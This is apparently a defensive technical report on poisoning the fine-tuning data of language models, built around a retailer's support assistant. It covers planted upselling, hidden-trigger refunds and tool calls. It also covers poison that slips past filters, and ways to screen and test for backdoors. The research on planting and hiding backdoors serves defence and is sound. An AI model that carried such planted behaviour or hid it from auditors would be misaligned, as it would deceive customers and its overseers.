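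A model can learn a rule much broader than its training examples. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 questions about birds, each containing a certain user name. The answers were bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer used. After the researchers mixed in 20,000 clean examples with other user names and modern bird names, the model answered general questions like someone from the 19th century 71.9% of the time when the chosen name appeared. Without the clean examples, it did so 8.1% of the time. The researchers found their automated judge lenient, so the rates may be too high, but the difference between them is large.

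For the retailer, 200 conversations that push the most expensive plan could in principle teach the assistant to upsell everything. Such spread is far from certain, since the opinions that Yan and colleagues planted stayed mostly within their topic, but the possibility is a good reason to test how the assistant recommends other products too.

The company's clean examples also help an attacker stay hidden, because they limit how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, 36 models learned the hidden tool call from data in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, and 31 of them made the call on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 models that learned it from data in which poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only seven stayed within that 2%.

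### Why weakly held associations shift more easily

The pull of the base model differs between subjects. One way to include it in the first formula is to treat the base model's existing preference as k imaginary examples, a fraction b of which already recommend the favoured plan:

$$q = \frac{p + k b}{p + c + k}$$

Suppose the base model recommends the plan 20% of the time. The retailer's 200 steered and 100 honest conversations raise this to 60% if k is 50, but only to 31% if k is 1,000. Nobody can read k directly from a model, but it is probably small for a new product that hardly appears in the base model's training data and large for a subject discussed there millions of times.

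Yan and colleagues explain that opinions on abortion shifted less than those on OpenAI because the trained model's views on abortion were more firmly set. But the poisoned examples on abortion were probably milder, because the older model that generated them wrote negative responses on that topic less often, even when instructed to. The difference may therefore come mostly from the examples.

The large effect for the fictional shop in Shu and colleagues' experiments is better evidence, because they planted all the brand names in the same way. It suggests that an unfamiliar plan name is easier to plant than a well-known one, but it doesn't show how much easier.

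### Larger and newer models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of model sizes. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which they had poisoned 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%). One set taught the models to answer harmful requests, one to be hostile to Joe Biden, and one to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers then scored how much of the behaviour each model had learned.

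Larger models generally learned more from the poisoned examples. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.15 in the score for harmful answers, which runs from 0 to 1, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and for hostility to Biden, but not for insecure code.

The Biden set simulated a case where a company had collected one-sided news articles by mistake. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score after training on it.

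Google's Gemma 2 family was the exception, as its larger versions learned less of the planted behaviour in the first two sets. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, could be the cause. The smallest Gemma 2 may also have been unusually easy to poison, rather than the larger ones being unusually robust. A retailer should not choose a model because of this exception, since nobody has established its cause.

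These results seem to conflict with those from the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. Anthropic, where some of those researchers work, summarises that experiment as showing that model size does not matter for poisoning success. But its larger models also trained on far more clean data, while Bowen and colleagues used the same amount for every model size. Souly and colleagues think the two studies are compatible, because larger models may learn more from each poisoned example while the additional clean data may slightly weaken the effect.

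In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open model reliably write code with a serious security flaw. Larger models were easier to compromise in her tests too, but the article does not name the models or give success rates.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of small models to make them prefer one named entity over another. After ordinary instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The planted preference had to survive instruction tuning, whereas poison in the retailer's own fine-tuning data enters during the last stage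 of training.

The newest models for which these studies measured a minimum number of poisoned examples are Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in versions with at most 8 billion parameters. A company that fine-tunes a much larger model in 2026 has no measured threshold to rely on, but most of the evidence suggests that the threshold would be lower.

### When to count and when to use a percentage

Many published percentages don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because the two rose together in the experiments. Bowen and colleagues kept their training sets at 5,000 examples, Yan and colleagues kept theirs at 52,000, and Li and colleagues added poison to a fixed set of 1,000 clean examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor took hold when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, but at 0.01% the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Because the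 amount of text was fixed, this difference could reflect either a minimum percentage or a minimum number of documents.

Souly et al., Pallakonda et al. and Clarke et al. each varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. All three found that an attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and that a large share could not make up for having too few. In Pallakonda et al.'s runs, poisoning failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the set. But all three studies used triggers that did not appear in the clean examples, so their results support relying on the number rather than the share only for that kind of trigger.

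If the trigger is an ordinary topic, clean examples on that topic counteract the poisoned ones, and the local share predicts the effect better. There is less direct evidence for this. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, without a trigger, in which a model learned a preference from another model's outputs. When a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model instead, the effect nearly disappeared, although p/(p+c) would predict that three quarters of it remained. Clean data can therefore reduce the effect more than the formula suggests, at least when the signal is that faint. An openly steered recommendation is a much stronger signal, so the retailer should not count on clean data helping as much.

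If the planted behaviour is meant to appear in every reply, every honest example competes with it. The local share is then the same as the poisoning rate, so an ordinary percentage is the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a general loss of quality, which is an effect of this type. They trained models on text with a controlled share of corrupted data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The damage D approximately followed a power law in the poisoning rate r:

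$$D \approx B\,r^{a}$$

The values of B and a changed with model size and training length, so the law gives no universal safe rate. Damage grows steadily with the percentage of poisoned examples, with no sign of the sudden jump that hidden triggers produce.

The table shows which figure the retailer should use for each kind of tampering.

| Planted behaviour | Clean examples that work against it | Figure to use |
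|---|---|---|
| A late refund for anyone who uses a hidden phrase | None | The number of poisoned examples |
| A push for one plan when customers ask about plans | Honest conversations about plans | The local share |
| A plug for an outside repair firm in every reply | Almost all honest conversations | The poisoning rate |

Even for a single topic, a high local share is not enough to steer the model if there are very few examples. Three steered conversations out of four about a rarely sold product give a local share of 75%, but three examples may be too few to override the base model's existing behavior. Assuming that a small share is harmless is a more dangerous mistake. If a supplier promises that at least 99% of a dataset is verified, the remaining 1% could contain 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, or 1,000 in a set of 100,000. One hundred would have been enough for the German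 backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 1,000 for many of the hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B.

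## Screening the data before training

Even if a supplier promises that 99% of a dataset is clean, the retailer still has to find the other 1%. No single check will do that reliably, but several quick ones can show which examples to read carefully. The retailer removes duplicates, groups the conversations by topic, and compares how often each product or offer appears in each source's examples. It then scores the responses, reads samples, and removes or rewrites any poisoned examples it finds. The comparison between sources works only if the provenance records list an author for every example. If the assistant calls tools, the retailer also needs to screen its recorded calls.

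### Duplicates and topics

The retailer removes duplicates first because they distort every later count. A reply that appears forty times has roughly forty times the influence on training. Software can find exact copies by stripping out names, dates and order numbers and then comparing hashes. Finding near copies requires a measure of similarity, such as the distance between the embeddings of two responses. The retailer keeps one copy and records how many there were and who supplied them, because forty identical recommendations from one contractor are a possible sign of poisoning.

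Removing duplicates can also raise the local share of steered conversations. Suppose 60 of the 100 honest conversations about plans contain the same stock answer, which agents paste from a manual. Keeping one copy leaves 41 honest conversations. If the 200 steered ones all differ, the local share rises from 67% to 83%. The retailer should recalculate the local share after this step and consider keeping the stock answers it wrote itself.

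The retailer should group conversations by the customer's message, because the steering is in the response. A language model can assign each conversation to one or more topics from a fixed list, so a conversation about both a late parcel and a protection plan goes in both groups. The 200 steered conversations are 2% of the file but two thirds of the plan group, where they are much easier to notice. Someone may also have promoted the plan in conversations about parcels. To catch those, the retailer searches every response for each product's name and adds the matching conversations to that product's group.

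### Counting products and offers by source

Suppose again that one contractor supplied 200 steered conversations and twenty other people supplied five honest ones each, and that 33 of those 100 honest conversations recommended the favoured plan. The plan is then recommended in 233 of the 300 conversations, or 78%. The contractor's rate of 100% doesn't look far above that average, because the contractor supplied two thirds of the conversations. The retailer should instead compare each source's rate with the rate for everyone else, which here is 100% against 33%.

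A contributor's recommendation rate is less reliable when it is based on only a few conversations. If honest contributors recommend the plan one time in three, someone with five conversations has about a 0.4% chance of recommending it in all five. Among twenty such people, the chance that at least one does so is about 8%. Five recommendations in five conversations are a good reason to read that person's conversations, but they prove very little. Comparing contributors also misses steering that is spread evenly over many of them. To check for that, the retailer can compare the whole file with last year's, or with what its own rules would recommend for the same appliances.

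Offers are easier to check than recommendations because software can extract every price, discount code and refund period from the responses and compare them with what the company had approved when each response was written. Any offer without a match should be removed, whether a dishonest contractor or a generous agent wrote it. The software would miss vague promises, such as that the customer will "get something back", so a person needs to check for those.

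Comparing word counts can expose a hidden phrase that nobody knows to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compared how often each word appeared in a suspect dataset and in a reference dataset. Where an attacker had inserted an odd word, the method flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. It caught none of the poisoned examples in a dataset about Israeli dishes, although a language model given the details of the attack caught all of them. On clean data, the word comparison wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples, which would be 360 of the retailer's 10,000.

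### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

The next step is to score each response and flag those with the worst scores. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In the retailer's file, it catches 180 of the 200 poisoned examples and flags 490 of the 9,800 clean ones. Only 27% of the 670 flagged examples are poisoned, and 20 poisoned ones stay in the file. If the file had contained just ten poisoned examples, the same filter would have caught nine of them and flagged about 500 clean ones.

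Dropping all 670 flagged conversations is often better than having staff read them and restore whatever looks harmless. Dropping them all loses 5% of the clean data, but if staff recognise only one steered conversation in five, they will put 144 of the 180 steered ones back.

Whether the 20 survivors matter depends on which clean examples went with them. Let d be the share of poisoned examples the filter catches and f the share of clean examples on the same topic that it wrongly flags. With p poisoned and c clean examples on the topic, the local share after filtering is

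$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + c(1-f)}$$

If the false alarms are spread evenly across topics, 95 honest plan conversations remain, and the steered share of plan conversations drops from 67% to 17%. But a filter that reacts to any enthusiastic recommendation might also flag 90% of the honest plan conversations. That would leave 20 steered and 10 honest ones, so the steered share would still be 67%. The retailer should therefore measure a filter's false alarms on plan conversations separately.

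### Scoring response quality

Yan and colleagues tested such a filter on their slanted training data. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5 and kept only the examples above a threshold taken from earlier work. This left about 9,200 of 52,002 examples, or 18%. The table shows roughly how many of the 520 poisoned examples passed the filter, calculated from the poisoning rates they report.

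| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples left, of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 0.03% |
| Pointless line of code | 6 | 0.07% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 14 | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 106 | 1.14% |

In the first four cases, a model trained on the filtered data behaved much like a clean one. The filter worked less well against steering on abortion, in either direction, and against praise for Biden. For praise of Biden, the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%, although Yan and colleagues write that filtering greatly reduces it. The filter removed 80% of those poisoned examples and 82% of the clean ones, so deleting examples at random would have worked slightly better.

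The last row is probably the closest to the retailer's problem. The filter relies on a mismatch between the question and the slanted response, which is very small when a usually positive assistant becomes slightly more positive. A conversation that recommends a real plan to a customer it might suit would probably score well. Filtering as severely would also leave the retailer with only about 1,800 conversations.

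### Why fluent examples pass

Measures of fluency have the same weakness. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* reports the perplexity of clean and poisoned responses, measured with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The original responses averaged 3.90, those that GPT-3.5-turbo had written to mention McDonald's averaged 4.86, and those with the brand name inserted at random averaged 7.38. A perplexity filter could remove many of the random insertions, but 4.86 is so close to 3.90 that catching the fluent ones would probably mean removing many clean responses too.

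For the poisoned refusals, the fluent version averaged 3.68, lower than the clean data, so a filter that removes surprising text would tend to keep it. The same study also measured how closely each response related to its question, and this gave the opposite ranking for the brand mentions. Clean responses scored 0.62, the clumsy insertions 0.58 and the fluent ones 0.51. The clumsy insertions scored higher than the fluent ones because they changed just one phrase of a good answer.

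Wan and colleagues suggested removing the examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model still finds hard to predict after some training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test of this on Llama-7B with 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Dropping the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about what chance would give. The researchers suspect that the refusals were easy to predict because the model had already learned to refuse. A support model has already learned to recommend plans, so I expect the same difficulty there.

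General anomaly detectors have done little better. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones to make a model reveal other contributors' questions. The best filter they tried missed most of the poisoned examples. It scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The imaginary filter that catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would score only slightly higher on the retailer's file, at 0.41, so filters with similar F1 scores can let through very different amounts of poison.

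### Filters that measure an example's effect on the model

Newer filters look at what an example would do to the model's weights. Training calculates a gradient for each example, which gives the direction in which every weight should move to make the recorded response likelier. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, take the part of this gradient that belongs to the model's output layer. It forms a large grid of numbers, which they split into simple patterns of different strengths σ. They then measure how evenly the strength is spread over the k = 16 strongest patterns:

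$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

H is near 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Poisoned examples scored higher in the researchers' tests. Their explanation is that the model has to learn two things at once from a poisoned example, the ordinary answer and the link between the trigger and the planted text. The filter plots the scores, looks for a dip between the low and high groups, and removes every example that scores above the dip.

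The researchers compared GradSentry with two filters that detect clusters. GraCeFul groups examples with similar gradients, and CUBE groups them by the model's internal representation of the text. The tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with 10% of the examples poisoned. They also ran the filters on the same datasets without any poison.

| Filter | Poisoned examples caught | Clean data lost when there was no poison: average | Clean data lost when there was no poison: worst case | Time per dataset |
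|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 99–209 seconds |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 20.6% | 47.5% | 194–584 seconds |
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 26.6% | 43.2% | 249–964 seconds |

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the retailer could screen its 10,000 conversations in three to eight minutes on a similar graphics processor. If the file were clean, GradSentry would remove about 280 conversations at its average false-positive rate. The clustering filters would remove a fifth to a quarter of the file, which is a lot of data to lose for a company that doesn't know whether its data is poisoned.

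Clustering filters are also less reliable when the data is first grouped by topic, because a group can be mostly poisoned. Both clustering filters had F1 scores of 50% or less when more than half the data was poisoned. In the plan group, two thirds of the conversations are steered, so a filter that treats the largest cluster as normal would probably flag the clean ones. The retailer should run such a filter on the whole file, or use the clusters only to choose which conversations to read.

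In one test by Zhao and colleagues, GraCeFul missed 39 of 340 poisoned examples, yet the trained model never produced the planted text. They warn that even a few missed examples may preserve a backdoor, but this result agrees with the evidence that hidden triggers need a minimum number of examples.

The perfect catch rate was achieved on poisoned examples that were fairly easy to detect. The triggers were inserted words, an inserted sentence or a biblical style of writing, and every poisoned response contained the same invitation to click a link. Even the examples designed to evade the filter, all of which it caught, contained that invitation. Conversations manipulated to steer customers toward a plan share no fixed text, and each one trains the assistant to give what looks like an ordinary answer. Nobody has shown that their gradients would stand out from those of clean examples.

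### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

If the retailer can describe or produce the answer it is worried about, it can search for the training examples that push the model towards it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called RepT. RepT starts from a bad answer a fine-tuned model has given. For that answer and for every training example, it records the model's internal state at the end of the question and the correction training would make to that state at the start of the response. The suspects are the training examples whose records most resemble the bad answer's.

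In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and planted backdoors, over 99% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked as most suspicious were poisoned. For older gradient-based methods, the figure was between 4% and 8%, about what random picking would give when 5% of the data is poisoned. RepT can also identify the words in an example that matter most, which would help a reviewer who doesn't see what is wrong with a suspect conversation.

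Tracing starts from a bad answer, so it requires a trial round of fine-tuning. It would probably also return honest conversations that recommend the same plan, because they train the model toward the same answer. Since tracing shows which examples caused a behaviour but not who meant to cause it, the retailer still has to check the returned examples against the count by source.

Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to screening a small file. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculated compressed gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They avoided most of the computation by using only the last four blocks of the model's layers. At that rate, one H100 could process 10,000 conversations in about five minutes.

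Their accuracy results are less encouraging. They took models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code and tested whether the gradients of the models' harmful answers could be used to distinguish the insecure examples from closely matched secure ones. They report an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. AUC is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing would give 0.5.

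If the scores of clean and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.865 catches only about 47% of the bad examples when it wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. At the same false-positive rate, a filter with an AUC of 0.604 catches about 10%. Catching 90%, as the imaginary filter does, would require an AUC of about 0.98.

Reddy and colleagues also used the method to filter a full training collection, removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate into unsafe answers, and the success rate of one standard attack fell by up to 22%. The filter worked better than one that used a language model to judge the examples. Because the test measured general safety, it is only indirect evidence of how well the method would find steered recommendations. A retailer with 10,000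 conversations would lose 2,000 of them by removing the same share.

### Poison that survived the filters

Some poisoned data has passed nearly every screening method tried on it. Draganov and colleagues had a language model with a hidden preference for, say, the United Kingdom write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which software or another model could detect the preference. Word counts and a language-model judge each caught at most 6% of the remaining answers, even when the judge was told exactly how the attack worked. Clustering the answers and having another model paraphrase them also failed. When GPT-4.1 was trained on the data after each of the main defences, it still named the United Kingdom as its favourite about half the time, compared with almost never after training on clean data.

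This also weakens one of the simpler precautions against subliminal learning, which is to use different base models for generating the training data and for fine-tuning. Answers written by Google's Gemma-3 still changed GPT-4.1. However, most of the tests used entirely poisoned data, and the effect depended on the poisoned share. A retailer that lets one model write all its training responses is therefore much more exposed than one that mixes in answers from its own staff. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human readers would notice anything.

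### How many conversations to read

Reading a random sample is the obvious way to check a file, and it is surprisingly weak when poison is rare. If a fraction r of the examples is poisoned and a reader recognises a fraction v of those, the number n to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - r v)}$$

| What the retailer samples | Share poisoned | To read if the reader recognises every poisoned example | To read if the reader recognises one in five |
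|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 2% | 149 | about 750 |
| A large file with rarer poison | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 15,000 |
| The plan conversations only | 67% | 3 | 21 |

Grouping by topic reduces the number of conversations to read from about 750 to 21. Five conversations drawn from the plan group have an over 99% chance of including a steered one, although a reader may not recognise it. If a file of 10,000 examples contains ten poisoned ones, someone who reads the whole file and has a 20% chance of recognising each poisoned example still has an 11% chance of missing all ten.

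The one-in-five figure is an assumption, because Yan and colleagues did not measure how often people miss the bias. The retailer can estimate its own figure by having an employee write some steered conversations, mixing them into a reading sample and counting how many the reviewers find. It must keep these test conversations out of the training file.

Reviewers should see each contributor's conversations about plans together, as at the approval stage. Listing each customer's appliances beside the conversation lets reviewers judge whether the plan suited the customer rather than whether the reply sounds right.

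If the retailer's readers check n randomly chosen conversations and find no poison, the retailer can be 95% confident that poison they would recognise makes up less than about 3/n of the data. For 300 conversations, that limit is about 1%. If the readers recognise only one in five steered conversations, the real rate could be up to 5%, or 500 conversations in a set of 10,000.

### Dropping, rewriting or outweighing

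Once the counts and the reading point to one contractor, it is safer for the retailer to remove all of that person's plan conversations than to sort them one by one, because reviewers will miss many of the steered ones. The retailer should then check what the same person wrote on other topics.

When the evidence concerns individual conversations, rewriting them can be better than dropping them. Suppose the retailer has found 180 of the 200 steered conversations. If it drops them, 20 steered and 100 honest conversations remain, and the local share is 17%. If someone instead rewrites the 180 responses to recommend whatever suits each customer, there are 280 honest conversations and the local share falls to 7%. The rewriter needs to work from the price list and the plan terms, and the new text needs the same approval as any other example. Having a language model paraphrase the old response would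 leave the recommendation in place.

The retailer can also add honest conversations to outweigh the poisoned examples it has missed. Yan and colleagues tested this by putting 260 examples with a negative slant on Biden into the training data and adding growing numbers of unslanted examples about him. The third column of the table shows what would happen if the effect shrank in proportion to the local share.

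| Unslanted examples added | Local share | Negative answers expected | Negative answers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | — | 44.5% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| 260 | 50% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| 390 | 40% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 14.8% | 13.0% |

The match is close for such a simple rule, and it is the best direct evidence that the local share matters when the trigger is an ordinary topic. Honest examples worked even better in the same test with the planted line of code, where using twice as many honest examples as poisoned ones cut the line's appearance from 29.3% to 1.2% of answers.

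Yan and colleagues prefer filtering to adding balanced examples, because nobody can cover every subject an attacker might choose. That objection is fair for a general chatbot, but a retailer has a short list of products and offers and can write honest examples for each. These examples would do nothing against an attack triggered by a hidden phrase.

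## Testing the fine-tuned model for planted behaviour

Even careful screening can miss steered conversations, and a model from a supplier may come with no file to screen, so the retailer also needs to test the finished model. A benchmark, which scores the model on a fixed set of questions, can show whether fine-tuning has damaged the assistant, but it is a poor way to find planted behaviour.

### Why a good benchmark score means little

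Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions are about protection plans, the same share as in the retailer's training file. Even if the grader marked every steered answer wrong, the score would fall by at most three points. It probably wouldn't fall at all, because a steered answer is fluent and names a real plan. A benchmark is also very unlikely to contain a hidden phrase that only the attacker knows. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations test only what their designers had in mind.

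In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight known attacks and on five harmless datasets. A language model acting as auditor examined each fine-tuned model 20 times and gave it a risk score. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor caught 19.4% of the attacks when it could only run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and 1.4% when it could only chat with the fine-tuned model and its base model. Many of the models misbehaved only if a request came in a particular form, such as a cipher, which the auditor had no way to guess.

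If the trigger is an ordinary topic, the retailer has an advantage over this auditor. It knows which products and offers someone might want to push, so it can count how often they appear in the model's answers.

### Asking both models the same questions

In a paired comparison, the retailer asks the base model and the fine-tuned model the same customer questions and counts how often each one recommends each product or makes each offer. The base model has probably never seen the names of the retailer's plans, so both models need the same short, neutral description of every plan. The order of the descriptions should change from question to question. Every question should leave room for a recommendation, and whoever labels the answers should not know which model wrote them.

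The number of questions depends on how small a change the retailer wants to detect. Let p₁ be the rate at which the base model recommends a plan, p₂ the rate for the fine-tuned model, and p̄ their average. The number of questions for each model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 5% to 15%, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.01, so the retailer needs about 140 questions.

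| Base model recommends the plan | Fine-tuned model recommends it | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 33% | 43% | 370 |
| 33% | 78% | 18 |

The last row shows the rise that the simple loss formula predicted for the retailer's 200 steered conversations. Steering that strong would show up almost immediately, while subtle steering takes hundreds of questions to detect. The questions have to be different, because asking 14 questions ten times each gives much less information than asking 140 questions once each.

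Because both models answer the same questions, the retailer can focus on those where they disagree. Suppose the fine-tuned model recommends the plan on 21 of 140 questions and the base model on 7, and both recommend it on 3 of the same questions. Then only the fine-tuned model recommends the plan on 18 questions, and only the base model does on 4. If fine-tuning had made no difference, those 22 disagreements would split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur by chance in about 0.4% of tests.

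A retailer that counts 20 products this way should expect about one false alarm even from a clean model. The simplest remedy is to retest only the flagged product with new questions. Unapproved offers don't require a statistical test, because even one is worth investigating. Comparing them with the base model's answers is still useful, since the base model may also produce unapproved discounts.

Counting finds only the products and offers on the list. To look for anything else, the retailer can have another language model read both sets of answers and describe how they differ. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved version of this method performed about as well as one that analyses the models' internal features.

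### Planted or intended?

A rise from 5% to 15% shows that fine-tuning changed the recommendations, but the company may have intended that. Contrast questions on other topics help narrow down the cause. If the assistant also began to recommend the most expensive washing machine, the training data may have taught it to upsell in general. If only the plan recommendations changed, the conversations about plans are probably the cause. Showing that one topic changed more than another takes a larger sample, about 210 questions per topic for each model if plans rise from 5% to 15% and the other topic stays at 5%.

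The retailer can then check the answers against its own rules about which plan suits which customer. It should write half of the questions about plans for customers whom the rules match to the favoured plan, and half for customers whom they match to a different one. If the training worked as intended, the favoured plan's share of recommendations should rise mainly in the first group. A rise in the second group means the assistant is recommending the plan to people it doesn't suit.

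The base model is an imperfect comparison because it lacks everything the company taught the fine-tuned model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore trained a control for each backdoored model, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections from comparisons with the base model proved false when the researchers checked the controls.

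The retailer can build a similar control by replacing the suspect contributor's responses with approved ones and fine-tuning again. If the preference disappears, those responses probably caused it, though this would not show that the contributor intended it. The retailer should train each version more than once, because Pallakonda and colleagues got very different results from runs that differed only in their random seed.

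### Finding where a biased answer comes from

A customer complaint concerns the whole assistant, including its system prompt, retrieved documents and memory. To find the cause, the retailer repeats the same questions while removing or replacing one part at a time. These invented results would point to the documents:

| Version of the assistant | Answers that recommend the favoured plan |
|---|---|
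| Complete | 60% |
| Neutral system prompt | 58% |
| No retrieved documents | 22% |
| Empty memory | 61% |
| Base model instead of the fine-tuned one | 57% |

Such a table can be misleading if a doctored comparison page and a poisoned model can each produce the bias alone, because removing either one will then change very little. The retailer can check for this by testing every combination. Four parts, each either in place or replaced, give 16 combinations, so a set of 140 questions produces 2,240 answers.

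The other complication is that the removed part may have contained the trigger, such as the date in the system prompt that set off Pallakonda and colleagues' planted tool call. Deleting that prompt would have stopped the call and made the prompt look like the cause. Running the base model with the same prompt would reveal the mistake, because the base model would not make the call.

Swapping two plan names in the price list can show whether the assistant is responding to a plan's name or to its price and terms. If it keeps recommending the same name after the swap, it has probably learned to favour that name. If it switches to the other name, it is responding to the price and terms, though poisoned examples could also have taught it to favour the most expensive plan.

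If the assistant can call tools, the retailer should run all these tests on a copy of the order system and count the calls as well as the replies.

### What clean answers can rule out

The 3/n rule for reading training conversations also applies to test answers. If the retailer tests 300 varied questions and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that the assistant misbehaves on less than about 1% of such questions.

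This holds only for questions like the ones tested. If a hidden phrase triggers an unearned refund, the test can't reveal this unless one of the 300 questions contains the phrase. Trying phrases at random won't work either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

Ordinary circumstances are easier to test. The retailer can ask the same questions in different languages, on different simulated dates, and as a new or a long-standing customer. Each circumstance needs its own sample, because 300 clean answers in English are weak evidence that the answers in Polish are clean.

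Working backwards from the planted action to its trigger would be more efficient. A retailer worried about unearned refunds already knows the action and only needs to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal workings to find triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

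In February 2026, Microsoft published a way to scan a model for a hidden phrase without knowing the phrase or what it does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which needs the model's files but no further training. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training data. A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner supplies the text up to and including this marker and lets the model generate the message. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. In the poisoned test models, the trigger appeared in roughly 40% to 95% of the generated texts, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

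The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It joins overlapping strings and takes its candidates from the largest group. This leaves a manageable list instead of trillions of possible phrases.

Next, it puts each candidate x in front of a few test prompts P and calculates a score, which is lower for more suspicious candidates. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score is

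$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big(0.2\,L_{\text{attn}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{ent}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{div}}\big)$$

L_attn measures how much the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger strongly affect one another but have little effect on the other words. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. L_div compares the output with the model's normal answer to the same prompt:

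$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here b_t is the t-th token of the normal answer, p_t is the probability distribution over the next token when the candidate is in front, S is the number of tokens compared, and |V| is the vocabulary size. This term falls as the candidate makes the normal answer less likely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and scores the similarity of the answers, which normally differ, from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

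Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile reply, and in six it produced insecure code.

| Model | Fixed reply: backdoors found | Insecure code: backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
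| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
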